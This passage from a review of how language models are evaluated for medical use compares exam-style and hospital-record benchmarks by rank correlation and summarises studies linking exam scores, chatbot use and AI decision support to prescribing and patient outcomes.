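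Guidelines and research papers aren't affected by a particular doctor's mistakes, but they describe patients in general. Any database of medical knowledge will list metformin as a treatment for diabetes, yet the pneumonia patient shouldn't get it while his kidneys are recovering. A detailed rule can include kidney function, as in the drug-safety questions described earlier, but rules help less when a patient has five conditions and the rules conflict. EHRBench requires its answers to appear in both the record and the literature, which removes some strange orders and also some good but unusual ones.

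An expert panel can judge the individual patient and accept several good treatments. The experts in NOHARM gave ratings within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. They agreed much more than the pharmacists who reviewed GPT-4's drug lists, partly because the scale includes a category for uncertain choices and ratings of 7 and 9 count as agreement. But experts can share a mistaken habit, and most of these worked in academic hospitals. Panels are also expensive. NOHARM needed 12,747 ratings for 100 cases, or about 127 per case.

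Language models are a cheap way to grade free-text answers, but the score can depend heavily on which model does the grading. Ren and colleagues had different models grade the same Qwen2.5-7B answers to 500 HealthBench questions. The score was 0.247 with GPT-4.1, the official judge, and 0.420 with GPT-4.1-mini. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which agreement between model judges on absolute scores was only 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

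ClinicalMC shows that the choice of grader can also change the ranking. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B had one of the highest averages on the English cases on the developers' main measures, but GPT-4 gave it only 5.1 points out of 10, the lowest total of all 21 models. The doctors gave it 7.3. Both GPT-4 and the doctors gave every model the same average safety mark on these cases, so that mark could not be used to compare them.

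NOHARM also uses a language model to grade answers, with much better results. The model's agreement with physicians was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78. This is probably because the model only checks which listed actions an answer recommends, and experts have already decided whether each action is good or harmful. HealthBench's judges also had criteria from doctors and still differed, so developers should test any such grader against people before relying on it.

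### The designs side by side

| Test | Cases | What the model sees | What it must produce | What decides the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 English test questions | A short, complete description | One of four options | Exam writers |
| RxEval | 1,547 questions from 587 stays | The record up to an order | A set of drugs with doses and routes, from a list | The doctors' orders |
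| MR-Bench | 1,000 stays | Diagnoses and admission history, plus a partial drug list in the medication task | Drugs or procedures from eight options | Recorded care |
| EHRBench | 62,786 templates, 960,067 questions | Three events | Usually one of four to six options | Recorded care that the literature supports |
| ClinicalMC | 7,079 cases | One stage at a time | Tests, diagnoses and treatment plans in free text | Case records and plans drafted by GPT-4o, with human checks; a model grades some parts |
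| MIMIC-CDM | 2,400 patients | A history, then the results it requests | A diagnosis and treatment plan | Mainly the recorded diagnosis |
| MAI-DxO study | 304 journal cases and a set of emergency cases | A short introduction, then the answers and results it requests | A diagnosis | The known diagnosis |
| NOHARM | 100 cases and 1,000 variants | A doctor's written question about a patient | Free-text advice | Three physicians' ratings, which a model applies |

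## Whether exam scores and record-based scores rank models differently

Exam benchmarks and record-based benchmarks would lead a hospital to choose different models only if they ranked the models differently. Comparisons of the two often mix claims about a difference in ranking with claims that models score lower on hospital cases or that their scores are further apart. Lower scores may only mean that the test is harder, and wider gaps may only make the existing order easier to see.

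Chen and colleagues rely on the wider gaps when they argue that RxEval measures more than the recall of medical knowledge. They point out that eight commercial models all score above 89% on MedQA but range from 58.9 to 77.1 in F1 on RxEval. (Vals AI's archive now has one of the eight, GPT-4o, slightly lower, at 88.16%.)

### Lower and more widely spread scores

A harder exam can produce the same pattern without any hospital records. MedXpertQA is an exam benchmark at the level of specialist boards, and its questions were chosen partly by how often language models got them wrong. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives seven models' scores on both MedQA and MedXpertQA's text questions. MedGemma is a version of the open model Gemma 3 with extra medical training.

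| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA (text) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 93.3% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 36.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 87.7% | 25.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9% | 15.7% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.7% | 11.6% |

All seven models score much lower on MedXpertQA, and the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grows from 1.3 points to 18.4, but the models rank in the same order. MedXpertQA is also an exam, so lower and more widely spread scores do not by themselves show that a test measures a different ability.

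The opposite effect appears at the bottom of the table, where Gemma 3 27B leads Gemma 3 4B by 24 points on MedQA but by only 4 on MedXpertQA, because both do badly on MedXpertQA. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect among 61 models run on a large collection of medical tests. The average score was 78% on MedQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA. The largest open models averaged about 29% on MedXpertQA and the smallest about 15%, but the same two groups were 53 points apart on an easy test of medical concepts. A test separates models best when it is neither too easy nor too hard for them, whatever it measures.

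The gap between two models also depends on whether it is measured in points or as a ratio of errors. GPT-4o makes more than three times as many mistakes on MedQA as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11.8% of questions wrong against 3.6%. On RxEval, the gap in points is larger but the ratio is only 1.8, since GPT-4o falls 41.1 points short of a perfect F1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.9. RxEval separates the best models more clearly than MedQA does. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the next model by about five points of F1 on RxEval, but by only 0.05 percentage points on MedQA.

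### The order of eight models

The usual rank correlation, Spearman's, replaces each score with a rank, so the best model gets 1, the next 2 and so on. For each model, *d* is the difference between its ranks on the two tests. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

If every model has the same rank on both tests, the sum is zero and ρ is 1. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect ρ, so a test that is harder or spreads scores more widely lowers ρ only if it also ranks the models differently.

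The table combines Vals AI's MedQA scores with the RxEval results for the eight commercial models. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | MedQA | RxEval F1 | RxEval Exact Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.37 (1) | 77.1 (1) | 46.1 (3) |
| GPT-5 | 96.32 (2) | 71.8 (3) | 48.7 (1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.09 (3) | 71.9 (2) | 47.9 (2) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 96.06 (4) | 71.3 (4) | 42.7 (4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.81 (5) | 70.6 (5) | 36.1 (7) |
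| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.14 (6) | 70.2 (6) | 37.6 (6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.43 (7) | 67.3 (7) | 38.0 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 88.16 (8) | 58.9 (8) | 21.7 (8) |

Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 change places between the MedQA and F1 rankings. Each has a rank difference (*d*) of 1, so the sum of squares is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/504 ≈ 0.98. The sum is 14 for MedQA and Exact Match (ρ ≈ 0.83) and 16 for F1 and Exact Match (ρ ≈ 0.81).

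RxEval's F1 ranks these eight models in almost the same order as MedQA, a saturated multiple-choice exam. The F1 ranking is closer to MedQA's than to the ranking by RxEval's Exact Match, which scores the same answers. The choice of scoring rule therefore changed the order more than the move from exam questions to hospital records did.

Even under Exact Match, the ranking changes little. On both MedQA and Exact Match, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are the top three, GPT-5 Mini is fourth, the other three Gemini models are fifth to seventh, and GPT-4o is last. Models change places only within the two groups of three, where Exact Match scores differ by at most 2.6 points, about as much as chance alone can move each score.

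This doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so two quite different skills can improve together. RxEval may well require something that MedQA doesn't, as its developers say, but if so, the models that were better at MedQA were also better at that extra part.

### How far to trust the agreement

Eight models are very few. If one treats them as a sample from a larger population of models, the usual approximation puts the true correlation between about 0.3 and 0.97 for an observed ρ of 0.83, and between about 0.87 and almost 1 for an observed ρ of 0.98.

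Much of the agreement also comes from three older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which are the bottom three on both MedQA and F1. The top five on MedQA lie within 0.56 points of each other, less than the margin of error of a single score. If the MedQA order of these five were random, ρ between MedQA and F1 would still average 0.76. Their actual order matches F1 more closely than that, and a random order would match it this well only about 4% of the time. But four of the five also lie within 1.3 points of each other on F1, so repeating either test could easily reorder them.

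MedQA scores also depend on who ran the test. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash at 94.3% on MedQA, 1.5 points below Vals AI's figure. The earlier MedGemma report lists o3 at 93.3%, compared with Vals AI's 96.06%. These differences between testers are several times as large as the differences among the top five.

The two tests may not have used the same models. Vals AI lists four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three score between 91.02% and 91.43%, and using any of them gives the ranks in the table. The fourth, an early version that answered without reasoning first, scored 86.73%, below GPT-4o. With that version, ρ drops to 0.95 for F1 and 0.76 for Exact Match. Reasoning settings may differ for other models too. Vals AI ran GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning effort, while RxEval's developers used the companies' standard interfaces and asked for only the option letters.

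Because of these problems, the true agreement could be noticeably weaker than 0.98, and neither test is a reliable way to choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The result is still not evidence that the two tests rank models differently.

### MR-Bench and the exception of medical models

MR-Bench, which has models choose missing drugs and procedures for patients in MIMIC-IV, allows the same calculation with different models. Ren and colleagues tested five large models on it: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and GPT-4o. Their MR-Bench averages follow the same order as Vals AI's MedQA scores, except that Qwen3 Max overtakes GPT-4o, giving a ρ of 0.90. Those two models were less than a point apart on MedQA. On the medication task alone, Gemini 3 Pro also overtakes GPT-5, by 0.6 points, and ρ is 0.80. Large general models again rank similarly on an exam and on hospital cases.

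The results are different for the 19 small models that Ren and colleagues ran on both MR-Bench and several exams. The correlations in this table come from their published scores.

| MedQA compared with | ρ for 19 small models |
|---|---|
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 0.93 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.83 |
| MR-Bench, average of both tasks | 0.53 |
| MR-Bench, procedures | 0.53 |
| MR-Bench, medication | 0.33 |

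Here the models' order changes much more between an exam and hospital records than between two exams. The ranking on the medication task, which is closest to prescribing, agrees least with the MedQA ranking. Chance affects the medication ranking somewhat, since each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and all 19 scores fall between 15.3% and 28.7%, but not enough to explain most of the difference.

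Exam scores seem to be a much worse guide to the order of medically trained models on record-based tests than to that of general models. The correlation (ρ) between MedQA and the MR-Bench average is 0.83 for the six general models among the 19, but only 0.13 for the 13 with extra medical training. One of the 13, ClinicalGPT-R1, seems to have had faulty weights, but excluding it doesn't raise the correlation. Both groups are small, so the exact figures mean little.

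This may also help explain why Alaa and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores on MedQA and scores on real hospital cases. Several of the seven models they tested were small models with medical training. RxEval's eight commercial models, for which agreement was nearly perfect, are all general-purpose.

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Adding the five large models to the 19 small ones raises ρ between MedQA and MR-Bench from 0.53 to about 0.77, because every large model beats every small one on both tests. A study that mixes very weak and very strong models will therefore nearly always find that exams and hospital cases rank models fairly similarly.

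### What medical training adds

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected material. Chen and colleagues compared three medically fine-tuned models with general models from the same families on RxEval, and concluded that the fine-tuning "does not transfer" to RxEval. This table shows the changes in RxEval scores alongside the changes in MedQA scores reported by the models' developers.

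| Medical model | General counterpart | MedQA | RxEval F1 | RxEval Exact Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 → 72.6 | 45.2 → 46.5 | 1.4 → 2.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 74.9 → 87.7 | 55.0 → 57.2 | 9.8 → 16.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | no matching pair | 56.1 → 57.3 | 9.9 → 10.3 |

The two models with MedQA scores gained 13 or 14 points on that exam but only one or two points of F1 on RxEval. MedGemma's MedQA gain may be a little smaller than it looks, because its score of 87.7 comes from a method that uses extra computation on each answer. The later MedGemma report lists 85.3 for the 27B model.

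"Does not transfer" is too strong for MedGemma, though. Its Exact Match was 16.7%, compared with 9.8% for Gemma 3, a far larger difference than chance would explain. MedGemma found about as many of the correct orders as Gemma 3 but chose fewer wrong ones, which raised precision from 50.7 to 55.3. F1 barely reflects this improvement, although fewer unnecessary drugs would matter to a patient.

How developers trained these models helps explain the large MedQA gains. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), a different group from RxEval's developers, describe their method in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They turned 40,000 questions from the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA into open-ended problems with one correct answer. For half of these, GPT-4o wrote out reasoning and revised it when a checker rejected it, and the model learned to imitate the attempts that reached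 the right answer. On the other half, the model practiced by itself, with rewards for correct answers.

MedGemma was trained on a larger model's answers to medical questions, including 9,275 from MedQA's training portion and about 200,000 artificial ones written using such questions as examples. Neither group trained its model on the MedQA test questions, but both models were trained on many questions of the same type, which is the kind of advantage Messick warned about.

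Practice with the exam can't be the whole explanation, though. When Chen, Cai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to give the correct option to the original multiple-choice questions, its MedQA score rose from 58.7% to 60.0%. Training on short written answers without reasoning raised it to 65.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 66.4%. When the training answers included long reasoning, the same two steps raised the score to 69.0% and then 72.6%. Learning to reason before answering accounts for about 6 of the 14 points gained. RxEval's prompt specifies that answers should contain only letters. If the HuatuoGPT models therefore skipped their reasoning, their RxEval scores don't reflect part of what their training improved.

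MedGemma's gains also extended to tests it hadn't been trained for. On MedXpertQA, MedGemma 27B scored 10 points higher than Gemma 3 27B. The MedGemma report gives a 10.8% improvement on an interactive test in which the model questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and names a diagnosis. The test's 200 cases come from MIMIC-IV, the source of RxEval's patients. Medical training can therefore help with hospital cases, at least for diagnosis.

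### A clear reversal

The best example of a changed order is HuatuoGPT-o1-8B against Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size.

| Test | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, four options | 72.6% | 57.0% |
| MedQA, five options | 72.3% | 58.2% |
| RxEval F1 | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| RxEval Exact Match | 2.7% | 10.1% |
| MR-Bench, procedures | 52.1% | 59.5% |
| MR-Bench, medication | 22.5% | 21.3% |

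The medical model scores about 15 points higher than the other model on MedQA, in two separate sets of results, but clearly lower on RxEval. On MR-Bench, it does worse on procedures, while the difference on medication is small enough to be chance. It also scores about the same as Qwen2.5-72B on MedQA (72.6% against 72.7%), but almost 10 F1 points lower on RxEval.

HuatuoGPT-o1-8B is Llama 3.1 8B with added medical training, which raised its MedQA score a great deal but its RxEval score very little. Before that training, Llama 3.1 8B was already almost eight points behind Qwen2.5-7B in F1 on RxEval, though the two were about level on MedQA.

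Llama 3.1 8B does poorly on RxEval partly because it chooses too many options. It finds 71.5% of the correct orders, more than Qwen2.5-7B, but only 36.7% of its choices are correct. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B has almost the same pattern. MedQA can't detect this problem because it allows only one answer per question. Choosing too many options would be a bad habit in a prescriber, but it isn't the same as poor medical knowledge, and clearer instructions might partly correct it. Both small models also score close to the F1 of about 40 that comes from choosing every option, so RxEval provides little evidence of how well either reasons about patients.

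RxEval and MR-Bench give different estimates of how much the medical training helped. On MR-Bench's medication task, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 22.5% against Llama 3.1 8B's 15.3%. Ren and colleagues also tested a version of HuatuoGPT-o1 built on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 22.0% against its base model's 21.3%. They attribute the difference in improvement to the base models. In these results, medical training raised the weaker base model to about the level of the stronger one but barely improved the stronger one. A hospital should therefore pay at least as much attention to the base model as to the medical training.

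Another reversal, between MedGemma 27B and GPT-4o, is less certain. In Google's results, MedGemma scored slightly higher on MedQA (87.7% against 86.5%). GPT-4o scored higher on RxEval, by 1.7 points of F1 and 5 points of Exact Match. But with the later MedQA figure of 85.3% for MedGemma, GPT-4o would lead on both tests.

### Medmarks: a more favorable view of medical training

Warner and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about medical models using Medmarks, a set of 30 open benchmarks that range from exam questions and medical calculations to finding errors in clinical notes and talking with simulated patients. They summarize each model's results as a win rate, which reflects how often it does better than the other models, with some weighting between tests. On the 19 benchmarks that software can score against a fixed answer, the medical model MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502,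 compared with 0.461 for the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B. For the 4B versions, the win rates were 0.378 and 0.321. The gains held on most of the benchmarks.

The evidence is weaker for other models. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, beat the general model it was built on by 0.552 to 0.500, but only the medical model reasons before answering. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model, scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2, at 0.559. For AntAngelMed, the paper's text reports an improvement from 0.517 to 0.552, but a table in the same paper lists the model at 0.489 and its base at 0.487.

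These findings don't contradict the small gains on RxEval, because a gain on Medmarks is largely a gain in answering exam-style questions. Warner and colleagues say that Medmarks leans heavily toward single questions and answers. MedGemma was also trained on the training portions of several Medmarks benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts.

Medmarks also offers a possible technical explanation for weak results from medical models. In early trials, Warner and colleagues noticed that small and medically trained models more often failed to use the required answer format, so a strict scoring program marked correct answers wrong. They wrote a more lenient program that also accepts the full text of an option. If RxEval's scoring was stricter, it could have hidden part of the benefit of medical training.

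The order of leading models changes most when they have to write free answers. Warner and colleagues ran some of the best models on a second group of benchmarks, with open-ended questions graded by other language models. For ten models with win rates in both groups, ρ is only about 0.24. Gemini 3 Pro falls from first of the ten to eighth, and the medical model Baichuan-M3 rises from seventh to third. Whether medical training appears to help also depends on the format. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its general base model on the fixed-answer tests (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly above it on the open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

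The graders may have contributed to this, since GPT-5 Mini helped grade nearly all the open-ended tests, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 ranked highest. But favoritism toward a grader's own model family doesn't easily explain Gemini's fall, because Gemini 3 Flash was the other grader on many of the tests. Most of these open-ended benchmarks don't use hospital records, so the low correlation isn't evidence about the effect of using records. It does suggest that RxEval and MR-Bench rank the leading models so similarly to MedQA partly because they keep the multiple-choice format.

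### The wider literature

*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) is the broadest attempt to compare exam scores with performance on clinical tasks. Kim and Yoon searched the literature from January 2023 to January 2025 for studies that tested at least three language models on a clinical task. They included 168 studies, with 702 evaluations of 85 models. For each task, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' results and their scores on an exam benchmark. They then averaged these correlations across tasks, giving somewhat more weight to larger evaluations.

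MedQA had the highest correlation of the 15 benchmarks Kim and Yoon examined, 0.59. Medical benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.79 on average. Kim and Yoon conclude that exams predict clinical performance only moderately well.

Their measure of "real-world" clinical performance comes mostly from exam questions and written cases rather than work with patients. Of the 702 evaluations, 66% were multiple choice. By source, 39% used written case descriptions, 23% quizzes and 16% board examinations. Many of the comparisons with MedQA are therefore between one exam and another, which should raise the correlation. The correlation with MedQA was 0.76 for tasks from board examinations and 0.54 for written cases.

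Other features of the study probably lower the correlation. The average task had results for only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping the ranks of two similar models reduces it from 1 to 0.5. The correlations between benchmarks use many more models with a wider range of ability, which tends to raise them. The gap between 0.59 and 0.79 therefore overstates how much less exams agree with clinical tasks than with one another.

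Kim and Yoon also had to estimate many exam scores from the same models' other results, because about 42% of the scores on medical benchmarks were missing. When they hid some known scores and estimated them, the estimates were off by about two points on average. This is accurate enough to separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, but not models that score within a point or two of each other. More than half of the evaluations were of GPT models, and the search ended before most of today's reasoning models came out.

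GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematics problems, predicted the clinical results almost as well as MedQA did, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with MedQA's 0.59. HumanEval, which tests programming, reached 0.52. Medical knowledge can hardly explain the correlations for mathematics and programming. Models that are better in general do better at mathematics, programming, medical exams and clinical tasks, and this general ability probably accounts for much of MedQA's correlation too. It would also explain why large general models keep nearly the same order on MedQA, RxEval and MR-Bench, while fine-tuned models, whose developers raised their exam scores more directly, don't.

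Kim and Yoon's own estimates of each model's overall clinical performance agree with this. Medically fine-tuned models did not perform substantially better than general models of similar size. They think this may be because the fine-tuning fits exam-style material too closely.

The correlation with MedQA also varied by type of task. It was highest for treatment, at 0.80. It was 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.48 for managing a patient's care overall and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text, which a model must do to find an allergy in a long record. The treatment figure is limited evidence that MedQA can be used to judge prescribing, because it averages only five tasks. If one of them had come out at −0.5 instead of 1, and all five had counted equally, the average would have been 0.50.

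## Whether either kind of score predicts the care patients receive

Kim and Yoon compared exam scores mostly with other exam questions and written cases, so their correlations don't show what happens to patients. Researchers need an outside measure, such as the drugs patients received or how many died, to establish criterion validity. Such evidence goes back decades for doctors, but researchers have barely begun to collect it for language models.

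### Doctors' exam scores and their later prescribing

Quebec's public insurer keeps records of the care it pays for, so researchers can link a doctor's exam result to that doctor's patients. *Association between licensing examination scores and resource use and quality of care* (1998) covers the first 18 months of practice for 614 family doctors who passed the licensing exam between 1991 and 1993. They saw about 1.1 million patients, about 114,000 of them elderly.

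Doctors with higher exam scores prescribed inappropriate drugs to slightly fewer elderly patients. For each standard deviation increase in score, roughly the gap between an average doctor and one who scores higher than 84% of colleagues, 2.7 fewer patients per 1,000 received such a drug. The uncertainty range was 0.7 to 4.8, which excludes zero. If the lowest-scoring doctors had prescribed like the highest-scoring ones, 189 fewer patients would have received an inappropriate drug.

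Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2002), in *Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care*, followed 912 Quebec family doctors for four to seven years and looked separately at their scores for drug knowledge. Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on drug knowledge in the exam at the end of medical school had a 12% lower rate of contraindicated prescribing, meaning drugs that a patient shouldn't have because of another illness or medicine. This finding is the closest to the claim people make about models and MedQA, but it is borderline, since the margin of error runs from a 23% reduction to no difference.

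Antibiotic prescribing didn't follow the pattern. *Predictors of inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care physicians* (Cadieux, Tamblyn and colleagues, 2007) studied 852 doctors who had qualified in Quebec in the same years. Exam scores did not predict the prescribing of antibiotics for viral infections or of second- and third-choice antibiotics for bacterial ones, and neither did a separate score for questions on infectious diseases. Busier doctors prescribed worse, and inappropriate prescribing for viral infections rose by 4% with each year in practice.

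Cadieux and colleagues suggest that the exam may test this area poorly, that doctors may learn about antibiotics later, or that these prescriptions may not depend on knowledge. The last explanation seems most likely for viral infections. An exam can only predict mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge, and nearly every doctor knows that antibiotics don't cure a cold. Doctors may still prescribe them because explaining this to a patient who wants them takes time.

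### Doctors' exam scores and patient deaths

In 2014, Norcini and colleagues linked doctors' licensing scores to patient deaths. According to USMLE (2023), a larger study then covered nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania and more than 1,750 doctors. Patients of doctors with better USMLE scores died less often in the hospital and went home sooner. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique of this larger study, points out that the study's authors came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that its exam matters. Another worry is that high scorers may simply get jobs at better hospitals.

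Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, addressed the second problem by accounting for differences between hospitals. They studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States and 455,120 stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older people. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam had an 8.0% lower death rate within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, that is about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Within 30 days, the death rate was 3.5% lower.

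Gray and colleagues also had supervisors' ratings of these doctors from the end of their training, which predicted none of the outcomes. This is surprising because supervisors watch doctors treat patients, while in the exam doctors only answer questions. It is good evidence that exams measure something that matters on a ward, at least for human doctors.

### Why the link may not carry over to models

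Every doctor in these studies had passed the exam and completed medical school and years of supervised work with patients. The studies show that among trained people, those who know more tend to do somewhat better, but they don't show what a high score means without the training. Similarly, drivers with better marks on the written test may well have fewer accidents, but passing that test alone doesn't show that someone can drive.

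A doctor's exam score probably also reflects habits that the exam doesn't test. Someone who studied carefully may also be careful to check a patient's kidney function before choosing a dose. A model's developers can raise its score without adding such habits. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's medical training, for example, raised its MedQA score much more than its RxEval score.

Knowledge may count for more in a model than in a doctor, since a model doesn't have to hurry because other patients are waiting. But even if the link between exam scores and care were as strong for models as for doctors, it would be of little use for choosing among the best models. The Quebec effects are for a difference of one standard deviation between doctors' scores, while the leading models score within a point of one another on MedQA.

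### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores with how well people did when using those models. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in written medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

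The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models or to join a control group. The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each person worked on up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers in total.

| Model | People in the group | Model alone named a relevant condition | A relevant condition came up in the chat | Model alone chose the best action |
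|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 340 | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 343 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 314 | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means they did so in a little under half of cases. People using a model chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

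In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model named the right condition, users often didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

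Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, attribute 12 of the gap's 61 percentage points to the way real people phrase their questions, 19 to the back-and-forth of a conversation and 30 to what people do with the answer. A better benchmark could cover the first 31 points. They argue that only experiments with people can measure the other 30, because those depend on human behavior.

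Bean and colleagues also tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20%. A model can therefore do well on exam questions about a condition and still not help people recognize it. But the comparison is between topics and involves only three models, so it doesn't show whether people would do better with a model that scores higher overall.

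Simulated patients predicted real people's results no better. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

None of the participants was ill, nobody prescribed anything, and the models date from 2024. A hospital doctor could give a model the whole record and would be better than the participants at judging its suggestions, so less information would probably be lost, but the doctor would still have to decide whether to follow the advice.

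### Doctors with a model

Most studies of models and treatment decisions have used invented or simulated patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, lists several. In a 2025 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to manage the patients in five written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

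A 2026 study by Liévin and colleagues comes closer to prescribing, because it included drug formularies, the reference lists of available medicines. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 21 primary care doctors each managed patients played by actors over several visits. Assessors rated 95% of the AI's plans for the first visit appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans. The doctors had to use an unfamiliar text chat, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The result is still strong evidence that AI can plan treatment well for simulated patients. Because the patients were actors, the study couldn't measure whether real patients would recover faster.

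The best evidence on this question comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The tool uses GPT-4o to read what the officer enters during a visit and comment on the diagnosis and treatment without the officer having to ask.

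An early study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool, including fewer inappropriate medications. That was one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 13.9 visits. These figures imply that the reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. The later trial shows that most of these errors can't have done much harm in the short term.

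Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and checked for treatment failure within 14 days. Experts judged each possible case.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear effect on patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI results in between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

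The trial also measured prescribing in live care, which is very rare in research on language models. The antibiotic figures below are for patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C.

| Prescribing measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Received an antibiotic | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) |
| Received correct treatment, including no antibiotic when none was needed | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
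| Poor or unsafe prescription when an antibiotic was appropriate | 14 of 48 (29%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Antimalarial drug despite a negative malaria test or no test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in correct antibiotic use or incorrect antimalarial use, but the groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed one. For correct antibiotic use, the results are compatible with the AI halving the odds or raising them by half. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis of all patients and found that spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI. The model cost about 4 cents per patient. The saving could come from fewer prescriptions or cheaper drugs.

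Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult, but patients did not do better. One reason may be that the officers often didn't take the advice. In 1,000 cases where the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert, the experts rated 92% of its outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. Most primary care patients also recover whatever the clinic does, and Penda already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve.

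### Selecting a model and justifying its use

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, argue that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify putting one into use. They note that many health AI systems with good results on stored data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, which follow patients from the moment a clinic starts using a system, and policies that reward such evidence. In an earlier version of the abstract, they wrote that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" readiness, but they later softened this to the claim that benchmarks often tell us very little about it.

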